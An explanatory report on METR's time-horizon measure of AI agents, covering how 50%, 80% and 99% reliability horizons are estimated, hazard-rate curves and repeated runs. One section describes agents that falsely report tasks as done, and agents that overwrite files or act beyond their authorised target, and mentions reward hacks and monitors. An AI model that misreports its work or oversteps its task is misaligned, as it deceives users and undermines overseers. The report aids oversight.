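# How Long AI Agent Runs Fail and What Oversight Must Catch

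## What a 50% time horizon says and what it leaves out

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that works through a task with tools such as a command line, a web browser or a file editor. The software around the model, called its scaffold, provides the tools, carries out each action the model chooses and returns the result so the model can choose its next action. An agent run is one attempt at a task and may take anywhere from a few steps to many hundreds. The trajectory is the full record of a run, including the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results. The person who set the task rarely reads the trajectory and instead sees the end of the run, typically a finished file and a short message.

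The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the agent has an estimated 50% chance of completing successfully. METR designed the measure to track how capable models are becoming, which only requires separating success from failure. People who supervise agents also need to know what the failures look like.

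### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks take a person anywhere from about a second to 30 hours. One three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, after working out the conversion rules from example files. An eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trades against past data run about 30 times faster.

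METR measures the length of a task by paying skilled professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary mean. METR leaves out failed attempts, and on the two suites that hold the longer tasks, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts. Task length therefore reflects the speed of the people who succeeded, and an agent's 50% success rate is not measured against a 100% rate for humans.

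The agent then gets the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which the organisation updates with new measurements, describes six independent runs per task, each with a limit on time and on how much text the model may process. A program scores the result. If a task has a graded score, METR counts anything below human performance as a failure. An agent can sometimes pass automatic scoring without doing the task as intended (a "reward hack"). METR looks for such cases with language models, keyword searches and manual review, and several people then check the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

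What remains is a list of tasks, each with a human time and a set of passes and fails. METR fits a logistic curve to it, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 for very short tasks towards 0 for very long ones:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and p is one half. With natural logarithms, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal (h/t)^β. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds by the same factor, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty.

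### The figures as of November 2026

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, had a 50% time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements of public models in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), drawing on coverage in The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The length of task that leading models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten if the pace held for a year. Kwa and colleagues had measured a doubling time of about seven months from 2019 to early 2025.

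The trend is more reliable than any single figure. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR had human timings for only five and used estimates for the rest. Within weeks the larger suite was also close to its ceiling, as METR's *Progress Report* (2026) acknowledged. As a result, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the specific number literally. By May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that suite, which is why the November update added new tasks. According to Faisal, the human times for these are again mostly estimates.

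Two outside reanalyses found that the weak point is the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic timing error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 40-hour horizon could then be anything from 17 to 92 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) dropped the assumption that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Across 228 tasks and 26 models, difficulty was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are a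 factor of ten.

METR's November update also covered work that no program can score. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR did rate Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. But METR has few such tasks, so a trend is hard to establish.

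METR's time horizons come from tasks with checkable answers, which matters for oversight as much as for forecasting because failed runs are easiest to detect on those tasks. When success is a matter of judgment, agents do worse, and someone has to read the work closely to detect a failure.

### Three common misreadings

Sydney Von Arx of METR's technical staff told MIT Technology Review that people are "reading too much into the graph", a remark quoted by the writer Derek Thompson. The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, but it is often mistaken for how long an agent can work unattended. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write in one go what a person would write in stages, so a task that takes a person a week may take an agent far less time. An agent can also run for days on work that is short by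 METR's definition. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems do not depend on one another. A long task in METR's sense is more like repairing a complex system, where each fix brings up new problems that only make sense to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

The human times also come from professionals who know their field but are new to the particular project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on fixes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held for longer tasks, a task that takes a newcomer 40 hours would take someone who knows the code about two to eight hours.

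It is also wrong to say, without qualification, that half of an agent's runs fail. That holds only at one task length. Kwa and colleagues found 80% time horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. With a factor of five, β in the formula above is about 0.86, and an agent with a two-hour horizon would have the following chances:

| Human time for the task | Estimated chance of success |
|---|---|
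| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 10 hours | 20% |

An employer who gives this agent mostly short jobs will see it fail far less than half the time, but 99% reliability requires tasks much shorter than 24 minutes. An agent passes some two-hour tasks every time and fails others every time, so its chance of passing a particular one is not always 50%. The whole table applies to tasks like METR's, which are self-contained, well specified and mostly about software. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

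Scoring reduces each run to a pass or a fail, so a run that falls just short of the threshold counts the same as one that wrecks the files it was working on. Treating a fail as a description of what happened is the misreading that matters most for oversight. Kwa and colleagues read 63 failed runs by two models now long out of date, GPT-4 and o1, and sorted them by cause. GPT-4 most often repeated actions that had already failed (12 of 31 runs), and o1 most often gave up too early (16 of 32). These causes don't show what a user would have noticed, because an agent that gives up early may admit it or may hand in half the work as if it were complete.

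### Four kinds of failed run

Users benefit from knowing how they would find out that a run had failed, for example if an agent failed the 56-minute task discussed earlier, writing a script to convert data files.

The agent may stop, report that it could not work out the rule for one field, and return the unfinished script with the gap marked. The user has paid for some computing and lost some time, but no bad data has gone anywhere. They can supply the missing rule, start another run or give the job to a person.

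A silent failure is a failed run that ends with no sign that anything went wrong. A script might run without an error message and convert all the example files correctly, but drop every record that has an empty field, which none of the examples had. If the agent had no hint of the mistake, asking it whether the work is correct will not help. The user finds out weeks later, when a total fails to add up, or never does.

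In a false completion, the agent reports that the task is done when it is not. For example, it writes that it tested the script on every file and all the outputs matched, but the trajectory shows that it tested two files and one failed. A user who reads only the final message can't distinguish this from a silent failure, and many runs are both. Someone checking the work can find the evidence against the false report in the trajectory, but they would have to test the script on new data to find the dropped records.

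Finally, a run may fail and leave side effects, which are changes to files, data or outside systems that the task did not need. Here the agent overwrites the original data files with its faulty output, and there is no backup, so another run cannot start from the same point. Agents can also act on systems that were never part of the task. OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target its instructions authorise. OpenAI's announcement of its newest model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a rate of 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards, and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a developer's test of its own models on one kind of overreach, and it does not give a rate for ordinary work. It does suggest that how models fail can change sharply from one release to the next, and a time horizon would not show this.

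When an agent stops and says so, its report is enough to prompt a fix. Silent failures, false completions and side effects all need a checker, meaning any test, person or model that judges whether a run went right. A check at the end may come too late for side effects, because the agent may have already deleted the files or sent the message. Preventing them requires a monitor, which is a checker that watches the run in progress and can stop it.

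A 50% time horizon doesn't distinguish between kinds of failure, which can matter as much to a user as the number of failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs on tasks at exactly its 50% time horizon, and 50 fail. If it stops and reports the failure in all 50, the user receives 50 finished results, all correct. If it does so in only 30, the user receives 70 results that look finished, of which 20, or 29%, are wrong.

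## How far 99% reliability lies from 50%

A 50% success rate can be good enough when failed runs do little harm and are easy to recognise. Where mistakes are harmful and hard to spot, an agent may have to succeed at least 98% of the time to be worth using, according to a note on the limits of time horizons by one of the original paper's main authors (METR, 2026). METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but no 99% horizon. Estimating one requires extending a curve from success rates that METR can measure to one that it can't, and the result depends heavily on which curve is used.

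### Two curves and their 99% horizons

The simplest curve comes from an assumption about the hazard rate, which is the chance that a run fails in the next stretch of a task, given that it has not failed so far. If the hazard rate never changes, success falls with task length the way a radioactive substance decays, and the 50% time horizon h is the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person time t. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, proposed this curve in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) and found that it matched METR's results about as well as the logistic curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He treats a long task as a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, so doubling the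 length of a task squares the chance of success.

Solving the equation for t gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

t = h · log₂(1/p)

For p = 80%, the horizon is 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. For p = 99%, it is 0.0145h, or h/69. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) makes the horizon about ten times shorter.

METR's logistic curve, in the same notation, is

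S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

and its horizon for a success rate of p is

t = h · ((1 − p)/p)^(1/β)

The fraction (1 − p)/p is 1/4 at 80% success and 1/99 at 99%. The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore determines β, which determines the 99% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found ratios of four to six. A ratio of four gives a β of 1 and a 99% horizon of h/99, while a ratio of six gives a β of about 0.77 and a 99% horizon of about h/380. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope across models of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a ratio of about five.

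The table applies both formulas to a 50% horizon of 27 hours, the top of the range that Kinniment and colleagues reported for public models in November 2026.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 8.7 hours | 4.1 hours | 23 minutes |
| Logistic, 80% horizon 4 times shorter | 6.8 hours | 3 hours | 16 minutes |
| Logistic, 80% horizon 5 times shorter | 5.4 hours | 2.1 hours | 8 minutes |
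| Logistic, 80% horizon 6 times shorter | 4.5 hours | 1.6 hours | 4 minutes |

The figures in the last column are extrapolations. Nobody has measured a 99% horizon for these models, and the formulas only extend the shape of the middle of the curve to its end.

These figures also fall between 2 and 30 minutes, a range where Fithian found that difficulty for AI models hardly changes with task length. An agent that just reaches 99% on 30-minute tasks is therefore nearly identical in reliability to one that just misses 99% on 2-minute tasks. A tiny error in the measured success rate could move the 99% horizon by a factor of 15.

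### Whether the gap is widening

METR measures only the part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons, and the ratio between those horizons has grown. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in early 2025, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of four. For two later 2025 models, figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) give ratios of 4.6 (OpenAI's o3, at 92 and 20 minutes) and 5.5 (GPT-5, at 137 and 25 minutes). In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours 59 minutes, and the note's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, a ratio of ten. With that ratio, the logistic formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds for a model that can do 12-hour tasks half the time.

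Much of this widening probably comes from how the curve is fitted. A logistic curve assigns near-certain success to very short tasks, but models occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The fitting procedure penalises a failure on a task with a predicted 99.9% chance of success ten times as heavily as a failure on one with a predicted 50% chance. To reduce the penalty, the procedure flattens the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one.

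METR demonstrated the effect by altering the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered record was strictly better, but the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours.

METR had already acknowledged in a January note that a curve with two adjustable parameters can't fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon. METR recommends a more flexible curve to anyone with enough tasks to support one, but says its own tasks are too few to fit more than a couple of extra parameters.

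When METR tried about a dozen alternatives on the same runs, the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of two. The version that best predicted results on tasks held back from the fit was a logistic curve with a single slope shared by all models. METR's figures imply that this version gives the model a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 35 minutes. The ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is then just over five, much as in 2025, and the 99% horizon is about two minutes instead of 20 seconds. The ratio of ten is therefore weak evidence that newer models are less dependable on short tasks relative to what they can do on long ones. But two reasonable fits to the same data differ sixfold in the 99% horizon, which suggests that the data constrain it only weakly.

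### Whether the hazard falls as a task goes on

Ord offered the constant hazard as a starting point that better evidence might overturn, and within a year it did. Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers and medical statisticians use when the risk of failure changes over time. Written with the 50% horizon, it is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k equals 1, this is Ord's constant-hazard curve. When k is above 1, the hazard rises over time, as it does for a car part wearing out. When k is below 1, the hazard falls, so the longer a run has gone without failing, the less likely it is to fail at the next step. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. For the people who did the same tasks, k was about 0.37.

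These estimates changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, Ord wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably do not have a constant hazard rate after all. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have settled the matter, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as its special case.

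If two agents have the same 50% horizon, the one with a falling hazard does better on very long tasks than the one with a constant hazard, but worse on short tasks, because more of its failures come early. With k at 0.6, which Ord says is roughly where the models cluster, the 99% horizon is about 1,160 times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would then have a 99% horizon of about a minute and a half, compared with 23 minutes under a constant hazard.

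Choosing between the Weibull and logistic curves is much harder, because they fit METR's data about equally well. Hamilton found that each was the better fit for seven models. The two curves give almost the same horizons between 20% and 80% success, but at very high reliability the Weibull horizons are 10 to 100 times shorter. Ord estimates that they are 20 times shorter at 99% success, which would reduce the logistic horizons of 4 to 16 minutes to 13 to 49 seconds. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve as the more plausible account of how tasks fail, but concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain". That conclusion is right, because the curves differ mainly where there is almost no data. According to Hamilton, telling them apart at failure rates around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 tasks.

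The falling hazard may reflect how agents behave during a run, for example if they settle into a task or correct their early mistakes, or it may come from mixing easy and hard tasks. Ord pointed out in 2025 that such a mixture can make the hazard appear to fall even if it is constant within each task. Hamilton roughly favors the first explanation, and takes the lower human value of k as a sign that people are better at correcting errors. But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the success curve alone cannot reveal which explanation is right. The cause matters a great deal for deciding when in a run to check on an agent, though not for estimating the success rate on a two-minute task.

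### Hard and easy tasks of the same length

An 80% or 99% horizon can also mean two different things, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the typical and the marginal horizon. The typical 80% horizon is the length at which the agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it would complete 80% of tasks picked at random. A user who hands over whatever work comes up needs the marginal horizon.

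At 50%, an agent's chance of success on a task of average difficulty equals its average chance across tasks of the same length. Above 50%, the average across tasks is lower. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on an average task, or odds of 4 to 1. Its chance is 98% on an easier task of the same length with odds ten times better, and 29% on a harder one with odds ten times worse. These two chances average 63%, well below 80%, because a chance of 80% can rise by at most 20 points but can fall by up to 80. Starting from 50%, the same calculation gives 91% and 9%, which average 50%.

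Moss estimated how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length, using a statistical model from educational testing that scores students and exam questions on a common scale. The variation was large enough that typical and marginal 80% horizons differed by about an order of magnitude. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 0.8 minutes, compared with METR's figure of 15 minutes. For the best models of early 2026, the marginal horizon was about six minutes.

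Moss first presented this as a sign that METR's published 80% horizons were ten times too long. METR staff objected in the comments that their method already pools all runs on tasks of a given length, both hard and easy, so its results should be close to the marginal horizon. Moss accepted that METR was not calculating the typical horizon, but doubted that it was calculating the marginal one either. A statistician who works with METR then described a similar model that is also meant to estimate the marginal horizon and gives 80% figures about twice as long as METR's.

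The disagreement most likely comes from how the two models handle human completion times. Where METR had to estimate a task's time, Moss's model treats errors in the estimate as real differences in difficulty. The statistician's model calculates horizons only from tasks that people had completed while being timed. Moss agreed that this could explain the shorter figures. Given this evidence, the order-of-magnitude correction seems too large, though there is good reason to make some correction. Even at 80% success, where METR does have data, two careful analyses of nearly the same runs produced horizons that differed by a factor of about twenty.

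The spread in difficulty should matter more at 99%. If the agent always fails 2% of the tasks of a certain length, it can't reach 99% reliability at that length, however well it does on the rest. The 99% horizon therefore depends on how common unusually hard tasks are, and a suite of a few hundred tasks contains few of them.

### Why METR does not report a 99% horizon

METR gives several reasons for stopping at 80%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time reliably. The result would also be much more sensitive to choices of method and to broken tasks.

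METR's January note calls for about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, more than METR's whole suite contains. So many are needed because an agent that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 tasks in a row about 5% of the time, so even a perfect score on 300 tasks only just supports a claim of 99% reliability. The tasks need to be varied because a narrow set could easily miss the kind that would make the agent fail in actual use.

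The scoring would have to be nearly perfect as well. If 2% of the tasks were broken or unfair, no agent could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero. The same flaw would hardly be noticeable at 50% success.

Even the 50% horizon of a leading model can depend on a handful of tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to about seven when METR left out the tasks it has made public, which make up about 15% of the suite. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning optimisation tasks that the model was unusually good at.

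METR expects the true horizon at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the ones it measures, and there is some evidence for this. In the 2025 data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. But both figures come from the same two-parameter curve, so their agreement shows that the slope β was not drifting as models improved, not that the logistic shape holds at the high-reliability end of the curve, where it may be wrong. According to the web version of Ord's half-life essay (2025), horizons at every reliability level grow together on the assumption that improvements reduce the hazard by the same factor throughout a task. Hamilton's fits are consistent with that assumption, since k changed little from older models to newer ones while the overall hazard fell steeply, but they are also fits to the middle of the curve.

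If METR's expectation is right and horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a gap of 69 to 380 times would take 22 to 31 months to close. Agents would then be 99% reliable on tasks they complete half the time today. Ord estimated about four years, using the slower doubling time of 2025. At the 3.6-month doubling time, a tenfold error in the size of the gap would change the date by only 12 months. Similarly, moving from the typical to the marginal 80% horizon delayed the milestones in Moss's forecasts by 10 to 20 months.

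The size of the gap therefore matters less to a forecaster than to someone with a task to hand over now. That person can delegate much more work with a 99% horizon of 20 minutes than with one of two minutes. The delay also depends on the hazard continuing to fall as fast on short tasks as on long ones. If models get better at hard tasks but still occasionally fail at trivial ones, 50% horizons could keep doubling while 99% horizons barely change.

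### Uncertain human times and human failure

Errors in the human times affect all of these horizons. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates used for untimed tasks fall within a factor of four. Such errors flatten the success curve. For example, if a task listed at ten minutes really takes an hour, an agent that fails it appears to have failed an easy task.

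METR tried to correct for this by adding more random error to the times, measuring how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to times with no error. With this correction, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and its 80% horizon rose by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. Under the logistic formula, its 99% horizon would rise from about 20 seconds to a little over a minute. METR considers the correction very uncertain.

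A different correction raises the 50% horizons instead, by 28% to 47%. METR leaves failed human attempts out of its task times, partly because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler counted those attempts as evidence that the tasks take longer than the successful times suggest. The doubling times still barely changed. The one bias this analysis could not test is that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could also change the doubling time. Timing errors are therefore a serious problem for any claim that an agent is 99% reliable up to a particular number of minutes, but only a modest one for the trend.

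People also fall well short of 99% on these tasks. In the data Ord examined, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of around an hour and a half. On 12-hour tasks they still succeeded more than 20% of the time, whereas a constant hazard would give about 6%. This slower decline could mean that people are better at recovering from mistakes, or merely that the data combine people of different ability. For trivial tasks, METR cites research suggesting that people fail between one in 200 and one in 100.

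Because of that figure, METR tried a version of the logistic curve that never rises above 99.5%. With β at 1, this ceiling halves the 99% horizon. With a ceiling of 99%, there would be no 99% horizon, because no task would be short enough for the agent to reach 99% reliability. If people have such a ceiling, their 99% horizon may be close to zero, and it is not obvious that an agent's should be much longer.

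Applying the Weibull formula to people helps test how far it can be trusted. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and k at 0.37, a skilled professional would have a 99% horizon of about 0.06 seconds. That figure is not believable, because the curve was fitted largely to people who gave up or got stuck on long tasks, and those failures are weak evidence of how often they would fail a two-minute one. The agents' 99% horizons are extrapolated in the same way, so a figure of a few seconds or minutes is better treated as a reason to doubt the method than as a measurement of the agent.

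An alternative is to drop the fixed threshold and compare agents with people on tasks of the same length. The online post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for this because human success also declines as tasks get longer, so horizons at a fixed reliability probably understate how fast agents are approaching human performance. The comparison helps an employer choose between an agent and a person, but if the job has to come out right 99 times in 100, the employer would need to check the work of either.

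## What repeating or lengthening the same task shows

An agent that succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks may have an even chance of success on each one, or it may always succeed on half of them and always fail on the others. Its 50% time horizon is the same in both cases, but users would have to catch its failures in different ways.

If an agent has a 50% chance of success on every run, retries help. Three runs of the same task will include at least one success 87.5% of the time, although someone still has to recognise the successful run. Withholding tasks from this agent doesn't help, because it is equally likely to fail any of them. If an agent instead always fails certain tasks and always succeeds on the rest, another run only repeats the failure, and the user gains more from knowing which tasks to withhold. A user who knew exactly which tasks those were could give the agent only tasks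 it would complete.

One run per task is not enough to tell these agents apart. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), a study with ten runs on each of 500 tasks, notes that published scores still often come from a single run.

### How often runs of the same task agree

Researchers use two measures for repeated runs. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds is pass@k, and the chance that all k succeed is pass^k. If an agent makes n runs of a task and c of them succeed, the estimate of pass^k is

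pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b runs from a. Four successes in six runs, for example, give 15 possible pairs of runs, of which six contain two successes, so pass^2 is 40%. Only one pair contains two failures, so pass@2 is 93%. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out, these estimates hold only if earlier attempts leave nothing changed for later ones. An agent that overwrites its input files has spoiled the retry along with the statistics.

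METR measured GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks near that length, which take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model succeeded in every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR aims for six runs per task. If each run had been a coin toss, all six would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

The table compares this pattern with the two extremes. It uses an assumed 50% chance of success for GPT-5 on each task where its results were mixed.

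| | Every run a coin toss | GPT-5's pattern | Half always solved, half never |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run succeeds | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two runs both succeed (pass^2) | 25% | 42% | 50% |
| At least one of three runs succeeds (pass@3) | 88% | 63% | 50% |
| One run succeeds, after withholding the tasks never solved | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| A second run succeeds where the first failed | 50% | 17% | 0% |

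Knowing exactly which tasks to withhold would therefore help GPT-5's user more than two retries would. The last row matters most to someone who runs an agent twice and investigates when only one run succeeds. With GPT-5's pattern, this would catch only one failure in six, because most failures occur on tasks the model never solves. Comparing the outputs might catch more, since two failed runs can go wrong in different ways, but pass-or-fail records don't show how often that happens. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a related problem in multi-agent systems, where agents built on the same model tend to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimates the risk that the whole system fails.

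METR says GPT-5 "always" solved some tasks, meaning it solved them in every run METR made. This is weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 90% chance of solving a task would solve it six times in a row 53% of the time. GPT-5 could still fail one time in ten on some of those tasks.

The pattern extends beyond GPT-5. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, 83% of model-task pairs had the same outcome in every run. If runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the task's length, about 60% would. That figure is already high because the data include weak models on very long tasks and strong models on trivial ones. The gap suggests that tasks of the same length differ in ways that persist from run to run. Some of these differences are specific to a model. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model allows some tasks to be harder for every AI, but it still includes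 an additional correlation between runs because difficulty and general ability do not fully explain how a particular AI does on a particular task. A list of tasks to withhold from one model may therefore not suit another.

Repeated runs also give another time horizon, the task length at which four runs have a 50% chance of all succeeding. In a preprint cited by Zhao, Merlet Echavarría (2026) found that this pass^4 horizon was, on average across models, 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon in METR's older data and 2.39 times shorter in its newer data. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would have a pass^4 horizon of a little over four hours. These ratios fall well between two extremes. The two horizons would be equal if an agent always solved or always failed each task. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, the pass^4 horizon would be about seven times shorter, assuming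 a logistic curve with the slope implied by Kwa and colleagues' 80% horizons.

Pass^k measures how consistently an agent solves the same task, so it can overstate how reliably the agent will handle a series of different tasks. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of healthcare administration tasks, treats pass^3 as its practical measure of reliability because such work must succeed on every case, not once in several attempts. But a clinic usually handles each case once. An agent that always solves half of the cases and never solves the others has a pass^3 of 50%, but only a 12.5% chance of getting three randomly chosen cases right. The ordinary success rate already gives the expected number of failures in one pass through many different cases. A pass^3 close to that rate shows that the failures are concentrated on particular cases.

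### What pairs of runs reveal about the hazard rate

METR's success curve cannot show that an agent's hazard rate falls as a task goes on, because the curve combines tasks of different difficulty and METR never observes one task at two lengths. Hamilton and Ord drew that conclusion from the curve in early 2026.

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard in every task, with a half-life of one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the others. It would complete 45% of four-hour tasks and 36% of eight-hour tasks. In the first four hours, 55% of runs fail, but only 21% of the remaining runs fail in the next four. The hazard seems to fall because nearly all the runs on hard tasks have already failed, leaving mostly runs on easy tasks.

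Zhao's proof that the curve alone cannot settle the matter uses a model in which the chance of completing a task is

p = exp(−Z · (t/s)^k)

Here t is the task's length, s is a time scale shared by all tasks and Z is the difficulty of this particular task. As in the Weibull curve, the hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1, but here k describes the hazard within a single task. With a suitable spread of difficulties, any k of at least β can produce a logistic curve with slope β. For a slope of 0.86, k could be 0.9, 1 or 3, and we couldn't tell which even from a perfectly measured curve.

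Comparing two runs of a task with one run of a longer task can distinguish these possibilities. Two independent runs of the same task both succeed with probability p², which doubles the exponent in the formula. Making the task 2^(1/k) times as long has the same effect. With a constant hazard, two runs are therefore as risky as one run of a task twice as long. With a rising hazard, a task twice as long is riskier than two runs, because its second half is more dangerous than its first, so the task that matches two runs in risk is less than twice as long. With a falling hazard, the matching task is more than twice as long.

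Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data releases. In the main analyses, no model had a 95% confidence interval entirely on the side of a falling hazard. The five leading models in the older release had intervals entirely on the side of a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches. GPT-5, for example, succeeded on both of two runs of a task about as often as it succeeded on one run of a task 1.23 times as long.

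The newer release gives less consistent results. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, nine of the ten leading models appeared to have a rising hazard. Using only runs from different batches, Zhao could test five of the models, and three of those still appeared to have a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks METR had timed people on, none of the ten intervals excluded a constant hazard.

The result also depends on assumptions that the data cannot confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent. If a faulty server makes several runs fail together, their outcomes match more often than those of independent runs would, which looks like a rising hazard. Comparing different batches removes this effect only if the fault does not carry over from one batch to the next. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and METR's choice of which tasks to run again must not distort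 that spread. The estimate also relies on the logistic curve for single runs.

Even if all of this holds, k can be read as a change in risk during a run only if a one-hour task is like the first hour of a longer one. Longer tasks may instead be harder from the start, and Zhao accepts that METR's data fit either explanation. The analysis removes the evidence that the hazard falls within tasks, and with it any good statistical reason to monitor an agent less closely late in a run, but it does not establish that the hazard rises.

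### Making the same task longer

Settling the question requires lengthening a task without making its steps harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

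All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. But when Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had to answer without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. Small errors would add up even at a constant rate. A model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy about 693. In this test, however, the error rate per step rose as the task went on, even though the researchers judged each update separately from any mistake already in the total.

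This could have happened because the growing record was harder to use, or because the model's earlier errors made new ones more likely. To test each explanation, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, smaller models were less accurate than at the start, so the length of the record mattered. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect with an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, so earlier errors also made later ones more likely.

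Models that reason before answering did not show this effect. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 were as accurate at turn 100 when every previous answer was wrong as when every answer was right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain why. Removing the earlier history helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

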